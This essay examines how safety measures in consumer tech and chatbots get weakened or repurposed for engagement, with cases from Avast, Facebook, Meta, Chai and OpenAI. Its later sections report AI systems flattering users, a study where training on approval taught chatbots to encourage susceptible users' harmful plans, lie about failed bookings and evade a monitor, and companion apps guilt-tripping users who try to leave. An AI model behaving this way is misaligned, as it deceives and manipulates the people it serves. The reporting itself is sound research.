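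Politico reported on the arrangement in late January 2022, and the charity announced within days that it had ended the data sharing. It had shared no data with Loris since its leadership changed following staff complaints in 2020, although the agreement remained in place. boyd now considers the vote for Loris a mistake. In *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service*, Crisis Text Line maintained that the relationship had been "open and public" and the data secure and anonymised.

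### How the second uses began

| Service | Second use | Type of use | How it began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avast | Sale of browsing records through Jumpshot | Advertising and market research | The company added it to existing security software in 2014 |
| Onavo Protect | Statistics on app and web use for Meta | Market research, product development and advertising | Internal documents treated it as a purpose of the app |
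| Life360 | Sale of location data, then of audience segments | Market research and advertising | It helped to pay for free services |
| Crisis Text Line | Access to conversations for Loris | Product development | The charity added it while looking for a steadier income |

Financial pressure explains Crisis Text Line's decision best. It explains Avast's less well, because Avast also sold the browsing data of customers who had paid for its premium products.

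The difference between planning a second use and adding one later can also fade over time. In April 2018, Avast began distributing its own web browser, which it advertised as "Anti-Tracking". According to the FTC, the browser came with an Avast extension that users could not see or remove. Jumpshot had been selling data from Avast's extensions for four years by then, so the second use that had been added to the older products was available for the browser from its first day.

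### Anonymisation and consent as defences

Effective anonymisation stops a buyer from learning who someone is. Crisis Text Line appears to have taken more care over this than Avast. By the charity's account, Loris worked with scrubbed data in a secure environment that the charity controlled, whereas Jumpshot sent detailed records to its customers. But even after names and addresses are removed from a conversation, a relative could still recognise the story. boyd acknowledges that identification might still have been possible, which is why the charity also restricted access to the data and its contract prohibited identifying anyone.

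The American privacy group EPIC argued that using crisis messages for commercial research was wrong "regardless of how the data is processed and scrubbed", even if nobody could tell who had sent them. Anonymisation was also not enough in the Onavo case, which raised the narrower question of whether people had a fair chance to refuse. The court accepted that Meta had used anonymised, aggregated data, but still approved a large penalty because people had not had that chance.

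Consent would answer that complaint if people understood what they were agreeing to. In one of the few cases where the response was measured, Avast invited users of some of its antivirus products in 2019 to opt in to the collection and sale of their browsing data, and fewer than half agreed. Avast had told them, inaccurately, that the data would be de-identified, so even fewer might have agreed if the description had been accurate. A parent who accepts Life360's terms may be agreeing to the sale of data about a child's movements.

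A person in crisis is in an even worse position to consent. Crisis Text Line gave people a link to its terms of service (ToS) when they first made contact, but Silicon Republic reported concerns that they may not have understood what they were accepting. boyd largely agrees, writing that "A ToS is not consent" and that nobody in crisis reads legal language. But boyd argues that other values sometimes matter more than consent, as when the charity calls emergency services for someone who is about to die and has not agreed to the call.

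That argument is persuasive for an emergency and reasonable for training counsellors, because someone could die if help is delayed or a counsellor doesn't know what to do. It does little to justify customer-service software, which could have waited until people gave permission. The charity let people delete their data by texting a codeword, but it trained counsellors to explain this only to those who asked.

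## Moderation classifiers tuned to keep users active

Large social networks use classifiers to detect harmful posts and show those posts to fewer people. Staff must decide how much a classifier's score should count, and they can base that decision on how often users come back. The classifier still detects harmful posts, but a commercial goal determines how much it limits their spread. This can weaken a safety system even if the network never sells the system's records or passes them to another team. It is a milder form of repurposing than Twitter's use of security phone numbers, but harder to detect from outside.

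### How a feed uses a harm score

Each time a user opens a feed, ranking software chooses which posts to put at the top. In simplified form, it gives every post a score:

score = predicted engagement − λ × predicted harm

Predicted engagement is the estimated chance that the user will like, share or answer the post. Predicted harm is a safety classifier's score. The weight λ sets how much engagement the company will give up to avoid harm. Lowering a post's rank this way is called demotion, and the post stays on the site.

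Suppose post A has a predicted engagement of 0.10 and a predicted harm of 0.60, while post B has 0.08 and 0.05. Post B ranks first if 0.08 − 0.05λ > 0.10 − 0.60λ, which means λ is above about 0.036.

| λ | Score of post A | Score of post B | First in the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.080 | A |
| 0.03 | 0.082 | 0.079 | A |
| 0.05 | 0.070 | 0.078 | B |
| 0.5 | −0.200 | 0.055 | B |

When λ is 0.03, the classifier lowers post A's score by 18%, so the company could truthfully say that it demotes harmful posts, but the user still sees post A first. A team that tried several values of λ and kept the largest one that did not reduce visits could easily choose a value like this, where the classifier works but changes very little.

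A weak setting also fails to demote popular harmful posts, which matter most. If post A had a higher predicted engagement of 0.20, λ would have to exceed 0.22 to put post B first. A λ of 0.05 would demote only the harmful posts that few people wanted to see anyway.

X (2026), formerly Twitter, describes feed software in which a model predicts how likely a user is to take each of 15 actions on a post. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. Blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights. Social Media Today lists weights from X's code, including 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report. With these weights, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a report cancels out a 47% chance of a like or a 5% chance of a reply.

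These negative weights measure what a particular user will dislike, which is different from harm. Someone who enjoys abusive posts will not report them. X handles spam, violence and gore with a separate filter that runs after the ranking.

The engagement side of the formula can cause harm too. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) describes a study of 715 American users, whose feeds favoured posts that clashed with their stated values. Replies made up 6.8% of their interactions but seemed to have an outsized influence on what they saw next. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said that angry replies had been the largest cause of such posts, and that X cut them by an order of magnitude when it gave predicted replies to friends' posts 15 times more weight. If so, X made its feed calmer by changing which engagement it rewarded, without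 a stronger harm classifier.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* points out that platforms often adjust their weights, so a published formula soon goes out of date.

### Facebook's "bad for the world" experiment

Demotion tends to reduce a network's engagement because people engage more with content as it gets closer to breaking the rules. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, described this pattern in a 2018 note that Facebook (2020) later sent to Dutch officials, writing that people do this "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Facebook had found the pattern with revealing photos, offensive posts that fell short of hate speech, and news.

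Zuckerberg argued that stricter rules would not solve the problem, because the same pattern seemed to appear wherever Facebook drew the line. The company would instead train classifiers to recognise borderline content, and would show a post to fewer people the closer it came to the line. Because of this pattern, posts with high predicted harm often have high predicted engagement too, so any λ in the formula above that is large enough to matter will push down some of the posts that attract the most activity.

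Zuckerberg expected a calmer network to make more people feel safe taking part. If he was right, the added participation might eventually make up for the visits lost to demotion, but a short experiment would measure only the loss.

*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020), a New York Times article, describes experiments Facebook ran in 2020. The company asked users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", and found that posts with a large audience were more likely to be called bad. Staff then trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad, and demoted those posts in the feed.

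The first version made objectionable posts less visible, but people opened Facebook less often. Facebook calls these visits sessions, and its executives watch the number closely. An internal summary described the results as "good except that it led to a decrease in sessions", so the team tried a second version that demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. More of the objectionable posts stayed in people's feeds, but sessions and time spent did not fall, and Facebook approved this version.

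The Times did not report the size of either effect, so the approved version may have kept most of the benefit or very little of it. Its wider reach is not much reassurance, because a company can demote twice as many posts and still protect people less if it demotes most of them only slightly.

Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, replied that no change to the feed is "ever solely made because of its impact on time spent". That is compatible with the summary, since a fall in visits can be decisive without being the only consideration. Osborne also said that the people who had talked to the Times had no decision-making authority, but the evidence about sessions came from a written document. That document shows that Facebook chose the strength of a safety measure partly by its effect on visits.

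The summary gave the fall in sessions as the reason for weakening the first version. It did not mention that strong demotion might have hidden important news, which could have been a good reason for the change. The model predicted users' opinions, and some people may call a post bad for the world because it reports something terrible, such as a massacre.

In the same month, after the US presidential election, Facebook quickly increased the weight of a safety signal, its private scores for the quality of news publishers. The change made CNN and National Public Radio more prominent and highly partisan pages less so. Some employees asked to keep the "nicer news feed". Guy Rosen, the executive responsible for cleaning up the platform, said the company had never planned to make the changes permanent.

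### Whether safer ranking always costs engagement

Later field experiments suggest that the effect of safer ranking on user activity depends on the platform. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X, using a browser extension that rearranged what people saw on their computers. The experiment lasted six months around the 2024 US election and had a final sample of 9,386 people. One ranking, which resembled the formula above, raised posts that classifiers scored highly for qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and lowered those that scored highly for insults or moral outrage.

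Taken together, the five rankings slightly reduced hostility between supporters of the two main parties. The gap between how warmly people rated their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Active time fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but rose by 19 seconds on X. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

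A company that judged these rankings only by time spent would keep them on X and drop them on Facebook and Reddit, although they had the same purpose on all three. The result weakens the idea that safety and engagement always conflict, but it comes from desktop use, and Stray and colleagues could not change what people saw in mobile apps.

The choice of measure matters as much as the choice of ranking. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes an experiment that made it harder for users of a social platform to discover content. The users saw 27% fewer toxic posts in a month but spent 35% less time there, so they saw about 12% more toxic posts per hour. The experiment did not test a harm classifier, but it shows that total exposure can fall because people spend less time on a platform, even if the content they see there is no less toxic.

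### Failures and deliberate reversals

Harmful posts can also spread when the system that demotes them fails. According to The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022), Facebook engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in October 2021. The feed was boosting posts from repeat offenders instead of suppressing them, and their views rose by as much as 30% worldwide. The engineers could not find the cause at first. The surge faded after a few weeks but kept returning until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022.

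During those months, the software also failed to properly demote Russian state media and posts that probably contained nudity or violence. An internal report called the fault a "massive ranking failure" that had exposed up to half of all feed views to possible risks. The fault dated from 2019 but had no noticeable effect until the first surge.

Osborne confirmed that Facebook had found "inconsistencies in downranking on five separate occasions" and attributed them to a software bug. The bug did not affect the deletion of posts that clearly broke the rules, and the company said the bug had no meaningful long-term effect on its metrics. TechHQ (2022) quotes a further reply that The Verge had "vastly overstated what this bug was". Half of all views is an upper limit on possible exposure, and most of those views may have been harmless. Still, engineers knew something was wrong and needed about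 five months to fix it.

Nothing suggests that Facebook wanted this to happen, but in January 2025 its parent company, Meta, deliberately switched off a demotion. Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* (2025) reported that Meta had told its ranking teams to stop penalising misinformation in the United States. Meta's analyses had found that its classifiers could cut the reach of hoaxes by more than 90%.

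Meta said publicly that it had been demoting too much content that its systems only predicted might break the rules. Platformer described the wider policy change as an attempt to please the incoming Trump administration. Neither explanation involves keeping users active, so the case shows that a company can abandon an effective safety measure for other reasons.

In a BBC investigation that MyJoyOnline republished in March 2026, a former Meta engineer alleged that a senior vice-president had decided to stop limiting borderline content that users were engaging with. The engineer's team had worked on reducing such content until the company began to worry about its share price and about losing users to TikTok. Matt Motyl, a former senior researcher at Meta, said that safety staff needed approval for new protections from the teams running Reels, Meta's short-video service, and that those teams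 had an incentive to refuse because toxic posts got more engagement.

Meta denies that it deliberately amplifies harmful content for financial gain. The engineer's account is better evidence than a critic's prediction because the engineer worked on the system. But it comes from one unnamed person, and no published order or experiment confirms the decision it describes, so this is not a documented case of reuse.

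Users could not tell from their feeds whether the cause was a weaker setting, a bug, or a deliberate shutdown, because harmful posts would appear more often in each case. The company's internal records would differ. There should be an experiment and an approval for a tuning decision, an incident report and a repair for a bug, and an instruction for a shutdown. An auditor checking the company's account would need a dated history of each weight and the reason for every change, since the classifier's accuracy could be the same throughout.

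### Harm scores in advertising

Companies also use moderation scores to decide which posts may appear next to an ad. For example, a toy company may not want its ad beside a violent film scene, even if the scene breaks no rule. X's published software attaches "brand safety signals" to posts and takes sensitive content into account when it places ads. The same release includes classifiers that detect spam and help enforce X's rules. X's overview does not specify where the brand safety signals come from, but if those classifiers also produce them, this is disclosed shared use.

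Sharing a classifier has an advantage, because it gives advertisers a reason to pay for better detection. The risk is that safety teams and advertisers tolerate different mistakes. An advertiser loses little when the software wrongly rejects a harmless post, since there are plenty of others to advertise beside, but the person who wrote the post loses an audience if it is demoted. If the company retrained a shared classifier to satisfy advertisers, the classifier might start to treat a survivor's account of abuse as abusive.

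This problem is easier to avoid than the choice of λ, because the company can keep one set of scores and set a separate threshold for each use. A post unsuitable for a toy ad can then keep its normal place in the feed.

Meta has used a fraud score to set the price of advertising. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces articles from 2025 based on internal company documents. According to the articles, Meta's software estimates the probability that an advertiser is committing fraud, and the company bans the advertiser only if that probability is at least 95%. Suspicious advertisers below that threshold have to pay more to win ad auctions. If the estimates are accurate, nine out of ten advertisers with a score of 90% are fraudsters, and all ten can keep advertising at a higher price.

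These "penalty bids" work much like λ, making a suspected scam less competitive without removing it, but Meta collects extra money whenever the suspected scam still wins. Meta said the bids were meant to reduce scams, and that tests had shown fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue. Those results support its explanation, but Meta still has a conflict of interest.

According to the documents, in the first half of 2025 Meta also barred the team that vetted suspicious advertisers from taking actions that would reduce company revenue by more than 0.15%, or about $135 million. The limit counted revenue lost from honest advertisers blocked by mistake as well as from scams. According to another document, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads with the highest legal risk, about 26 times the limit. Meta said that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was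 not a hard limit. It also said it had reduced user reports of scam ads by 58% in 18 months.

### Chai's claim that safety keeps users

A company would have less reason to weaken a safety measure if safer products kept more users. Lu, Korshuk and colleagues (2023), in *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight*, argued that this can happen. They worked for Chai Research, which runs a chatbot app. They assigned separate groups of new users to five versions of its chatbot and compared the share of each group that returned 30 days after signing up.

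All five versions started from the same open language model. The researchers trained some of them on edits that Chai's users had made to the chatbot's answers. They removed unsafe edits with OpenAI's moderation classifier, then measured the safety of 10,000 answers from each version with a different classifier to avoid building and grading the product with the same tool.

| Version of the chatbot | Average safety score | 30-day user retention compared with the first version |
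|---|---|---|
| Trained on novels and other literature | 50.5% | Baseline |
| Trained further on safer literature | 60.0% | +13.7% |
| Trained further on safe user edits | 70.2% | +20.6% |
| Trained further on all user edits | 45.7% | +27.6% |
| Trained on all user edits, with a moderation layer | 62.2% | +34.5% |

The extra training seems to have mattered more than safety in keeping users. Users seem to prefer the safer chatbots in the first three rows, but each version also had more training than the one before. The chatbot in the fourth row was the least safe of the five, and it kept more users than the safest one.

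The last two rows better support Chai's claim, because their chatbots differed only in the moderation layer. Adding the layer raised user retention from 27.6% to 34.5% above the baseline, a relative increase of about 5%. But another safety measure seemed to put users off. The chatbot trained only on safe edits kept about 5% fewer users than the one trained on all edits, though having less training material could explain some of the difference.

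Both differences are hard to judge because Lu and colleagues do not report how many people were in each group, what share of them came back, or how much the results might vary by chance. The paper also has a placeholder where the average length of an answer should be. It describes the moderation layer as rejecting unsafe "user responses", which could mean either what people typed or what the chatbot answered.

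The safety score is also narrow because its classifier detects only toxic language. A chatbot that politely encouraged someone to stop eating could score well. User retention is an imperfect measure of enjoyment, because people who have become dependent on a chatbot also come back.

Lu and colleagues say they take an "unbiased stance" and conclude that safety can "benefit business goals", but every author worked for Chai, which benefits when users return. The result could still be correct, but the company's interest makes independent replication important, especially because Chai chose both the measure of success and the versions to compare.

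More recent tests give little sign that the wider industry has found safety to be good for business. In *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, presented in February 2026, Wei, Zhang and Tyson put 5,000 questions to chatbots on 16 popular services, not including Chai. On average, the services gave unsafe answers to 65.1% of the questions, compared with 17.7% for the general-purpose models used as a baseline. The researchers deliberately chose difficult questions, so ordinary conversations should go wrong much less often. Even so, if moderation reliably increased user retention, more of these competing services would probably have adopted it.

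### When safety and user retention conflict

In Chai's results, user retention was highest for the chatbot with a safety score of 62.2%, and Lu and colleagues treat scores between 62.2% and 70.2% as the best range for keeping users. A company that wanted safety only to retain users would have no motive to go beyond that range, even if a safer chatbot prevented serious harm. If a later test showed that the moderation layer drove users away, the company would have a reason to remove it.

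In 2020, Facebook instead looked for a way to reduce bad posts without losing sessions. Safety measures did not have to increase visits, but they could not noticeably reduce them. Meta at least accepted some loss when it set a 0.15% allowance for acting against scams. Such a limit can still be far too small, and a company that sets one before measuring the harm cannot know whether it is reasonable.

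The pressure can also affect research outside the companies. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a guide to running feed experiments, notes that companies are more likely to find a change attractive if it does little to disrupt engagement. This is sensible advice for researchers who want their work to be used, but it also gives them a reason to pass over protections that work well and reduce visits.

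Companies have a fair reason to look at user retention. A filter that blocks harmless conversations will annoy people, and some may move to a service with no protection. A sudden fall in visits is a useful warning that a classifier might be making mistakes, and staff should then examine what it blocked.

Average user retention cannot show whether a safety measure is worth having. Suppose a filter prevents serious harm to one user in 10,000 and irritates one in 100 so much that they leave. Among a million users, it would protect 100 and drive away 10,000. The filter would look like a failure in the retention figures, because the 100 people it protected are too few to affect them.

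## User feedback and distress detection in chatbot training

A chatbot company trains the model that writes every answer, while a social network chooses among posts that people have already written. The chatbot company can train its model on what users liked, so pressure to keep users active can change the advice a distressed person receives.

### How approval becomes a reward

A company first trains a language model on a large body of text and on examples of good answers, then uses reinforcement learning to adjust it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process roughly as follows:

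1. The company gives the model a prompt, and the model writes answers.
2. Several reward signals rate each answer. They may measure whether it is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's rules for the model, and whether users like it.
3. Each signal has a weight, which sets how much it counts towards the overall rating.
4. The training software adjusts the model so that highly rated answers become more likely and the others less likely.

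Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can supply one of these signals. A company can train a second model on old ratings to predict whether users would approve of new, unrated answers.

In simplified form, the rating is:

reward = quality + β × approval

Suppose the reward is quality + β × approval, where quality combines all the other signals and β is the weight on approval. A user asks about a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The flattering answer earns the higher reward if 0.6 + 0.9β > 0.8 + 0.5β, or β > 0.5.

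| β | Reward for the candid answer | Reward for the flattering answer | Answer that training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | Candid |
| 0.25 | 0.925 | 0.825 | Candid |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.05 | Neither |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.50 | Flattering |

A small β can be useful because it helps training choose the clearer or kinder of two equally accurate answers. But nobody knows the tipping point in advance, and it differs from prompt to prompt.

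The company can also pass the tipping point without changing β. If it halves the weight on quality, training favors flattery once β is above 0.25. A team that adds several new signals, each harmless when tested alone, could lower the weight on quality this way.

Staff choose β, just as they choose the weight on harm in a feed's ranking formula. A change to the feed's weight affects results at once, but training builds the effect of β into the model. To undo it, the company has to restore an earlier version or retrain the model.

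### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter its user and agree too readily. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model praised people excessively, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, published on 2 May, said the update had combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and recent data, and had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment and did not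 publish the weights, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the problem came from the ratings.

Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, but none of the tests it required for a launch measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

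The A/B test was a poor check for this fault because it measured, among other things, the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the company had just used to train the model. A model trained to earn approval should get more of it, whether its answers have become better or only more flattering.

User retention also counted in the update's favour, according to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). Four employees told the newspaper that people in the test were more likely to come back daily to this version. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected that it was too eager to keep conversations going. OpenAI's account lists "usage patterns" among its A/B test measures but does not mention the retention result.

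By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and the restored version was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. ChatGPT's default model became less validating only in August, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o.

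After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even if the A/B results were good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. This should help with flattery that people soon tire of, but it would help less with users who have become dependent on the chatbot, because they may stay satisfied for months.

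The GPT-4o episode is not a documented case of safety monitoring being reused. Companies collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to learn which answers users like, so training a chatbot on them is close to their intended use. The episode does show how strong the optimisation pressure can be, since user approval and return visits outweighed the testers' doubts.

### Models that treat susceptible users differently

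Five months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that training on approval could produce behavior worse than general flattery. The researchers started with a small open model that its maker had already trained for safety. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers then trained the model on the ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

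In one setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved if it encouraged them. In another, a booking chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users tended to give bad ratings when it told them about the error. Within a few rounds of training, the therapy chatbot was encouraging harmful plans and the booking chatbot was claiming that failed bookings had succeeded.

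The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only some users reward harmful encouragement. Even when these susceptible users were just 2% of all users, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

An example with invented numbers shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose susceptible users give encouragement an approval score of 0.9 and caution 0.3, while other users give encouragement 0.1 and caution 0.7.

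| What the chatbot does | Average approval if 2% of users are susceptible |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 0.116 |
| Cautions everyone | 0.692 |
| Encourages only susceptible users | 0.704 |

Singling out the susceptible users raises the average by only 0.012, but training still rewards it. A test that averages over all users could easily miss the change. In the experiment with 2% susceptible users, the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were no different from before training.

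Williams and colleagues tried adding ordinary safety examples to the training data, but this had little effect on the therapy chatbot, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. It stopped the booking chatbot from lying, but the chatbot learned to discourage people from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. Training against a monitor can make the monitor less informative, because the training leaves in place the behaviour that the monitor misses.

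These were small models by today's standards, and the simulated users gave unusually clear signs of being susceptible. Commercial training also combines approval with other signals. Still, Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in larger models of up to 27 billion parameters. They also cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead real people about factual and coding questions.

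The GPT-4o update later provided evidence of a less targeted effect in a product with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI described a model that became more flattering in general, and gave no evidence that it singled out susceptible people. A chatbot can still affect these people more than others without singling them out. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. The cases do not establish that the chatbot caused each crisis, and they cover several versions of the model.

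### From emotion research to live detection

In spring 2025, OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. But its researchers already had classifiers that could detect emotional cues, which they had built for a study with the MIT Media Lab.

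*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) describes 25 of these classifiers. Five looked for broad themes in a conversation: loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and possible dependence on the chatbot. The other 20 looked for narrower cues, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot calling someone "honey". Each classifier was a written question that a language model answered with yes, no or unsure. To save work, the software ran a narrow classifier only if a related broad one was positive.

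The researchers ran about 36 million of these classifications on more than 3 million conversations, and nobody read the text. They kept only the labels, which they linked to internal user identifiers to follow people over time, including about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode over three months.

A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional cues. In the study's survey and in a separate 28-day experiment with 981 people, very heavy users showed more signs of emotional dependence. This is a correlation, so lonely people may talk to a chatbot more, heavy use may make people lonelier, or both.

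OpenAI has since made distress detection part of the product. In September 2025, it was beginning to route conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). The following month, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many people showed such signs. The user numbers below are based on 800 million weekly users, the figure in Hill and Valentino-DeVries's article.

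| Possible sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of users |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap. OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods improved, and said it had to accept some false alarms to find enough of the real cases.

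When a condition is this rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases even if the classifier is good. Suppose 150 of 100,000 users are considering suicide. A classifier that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else would flag 135 people correctly and 499 by mistake, so nearly four out of five flagged users would not be considering suicide.

The work on distress seems to have made ChatGPT safer. In a comparison organised by OpenAI, clinicians found that an updated GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers in difficult conversations than GPT-4o. There is also outside support for this. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews technology for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford compared the two models in October 2025. They found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed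 over a long conversation. OpenAI replied that it had made "meaningful improvements" to its safeguards in long conversations.

### How distress scores could serve user retention

A company could use the same scores to keep people coming back, in at least three ways.

One is to change the threshold at which a safer model takes over. In the example above, suppose the company requires stronger evidence before flagging anyone. The classifier now finds 60% of the users at risk and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. False alarms fall from 499 to about 100, so fewer people get an unexpectedly cautious answer, and more of them may return. But 45 more people at risk stay with the ordinary model. If the company judged the change by average user retention, it would probably consider the change an improvement.

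Second, staff could search for accounts with high scores for loneliness or attachment and target their owners with a warmer chatbot personality, a subscription offer or a well-timed notification. This would be easy if the scores were already linked to user identifiers, as they were in the MIT study.

A third use of the scores would be to include them in the training reward. If emotional dependence predicts return visits, a company could train a model to produce conversations that score highly for dependence. The training would then encourage the unhealthy attachment that researchers built the classifier to detect.

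Reuse is feared here, but the MIT study, OpenAI's own publications and the Times investigation do not show that OpenAI has used distress or emotion scores to increase user retention. The uses OpenAI describes are protective. It trains its models to encourage relationships with other people and has added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. In an earlier post, it reported that GPT-5 had improved at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance.

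Phang and colleagues published the questions used in their classifiers, so anyone with a language model and a store of conversations could do the same things without access to OpenAI's data. The researchers meant the results to describe general patterns, and they warn that the classifiers may sometimes misclassify a conversation. A company that used the classifiers to select individual users would be ignoring that warning.

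### Companion apps that ask users not to leave

Some chatbots already use emotional appeals to keep people talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six popular apps that offer chatbots as friends, partners or sources of support. A language model played a user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a goodbye and recorded the reply. They repeated this 200 times for each app.

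A reply to a user's goodbye counted as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something they would miss or ignored the goodbye. Such replies made up 59% of replies on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five apps. The sixth app, Flourish, focuses on wellbeing and produced none, so a companion app can evidently work without them.

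To test whether the appeals work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk to a purpose-built chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read one of these replies, or a slightly different neutral one, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further time spent | Intention to stop using the app, out of 100 |
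|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hints that there is one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 seconds | 70 |

The hint was the most effective at keeping people in the chat, and it did not make them significantly more likely to want to quit the app. A company that tracked only these two measures would have good reason to use it. The more aggressive replies also kept people in the chat at first but seemed likely to drive them away later, so a company that tracked long-term retention might drop those replies even if it didn't care about ethics.

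Curiosity explained the extra messages people sent after the hint, and anger played a part in all five cases. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations that had continued after a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, but an engagement metric would still count those messages in the chatbot's favour.

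De Freitas and colleagues could not tell whether the apps' behaviour came from training, developers' instructions or some side effect. The behaviour also required no safety data, because the apps were responding to users' goodbyes, which are ordinary messages. The study therefore does not document the reuse of safety monitoring, but it does show that a chatbot can respond manipulatively to what a person has just written without looking up a stored score.

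### Pressure after GPT-5

OpenAI's safer model, GPT-5, drew praise, but some users complained that it was cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version was not connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who learned of the message from four employees, report that it linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

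A faster or more accurate chatbot could also attract more users, so the goal did not require weaker protection. But Turley's message linked the disappointing figures to the safer version, which would have given staff a reason to look for safety measures to weaken.

On 1 December, Altman declared a "code red". According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025), this delayed work on advertising and autonomous agents so that staff could improve ChatGPT. Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Altman wanted to make "better use of user signals". Altman also wanted OpenAI's models to lead LM Arena, a ranking in which people choose the better of two answers.

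Tangermann interpreted this as a plan to increase engagement even if the models became more sycophantic. That is a reasonable concern so soon after the GPT-4o update, but "user signals" could also mean reports of mistakes, and the coverage does not mention distress scores. Fortune (2025) reported that Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, described the code red as "a way of forcing company focus."

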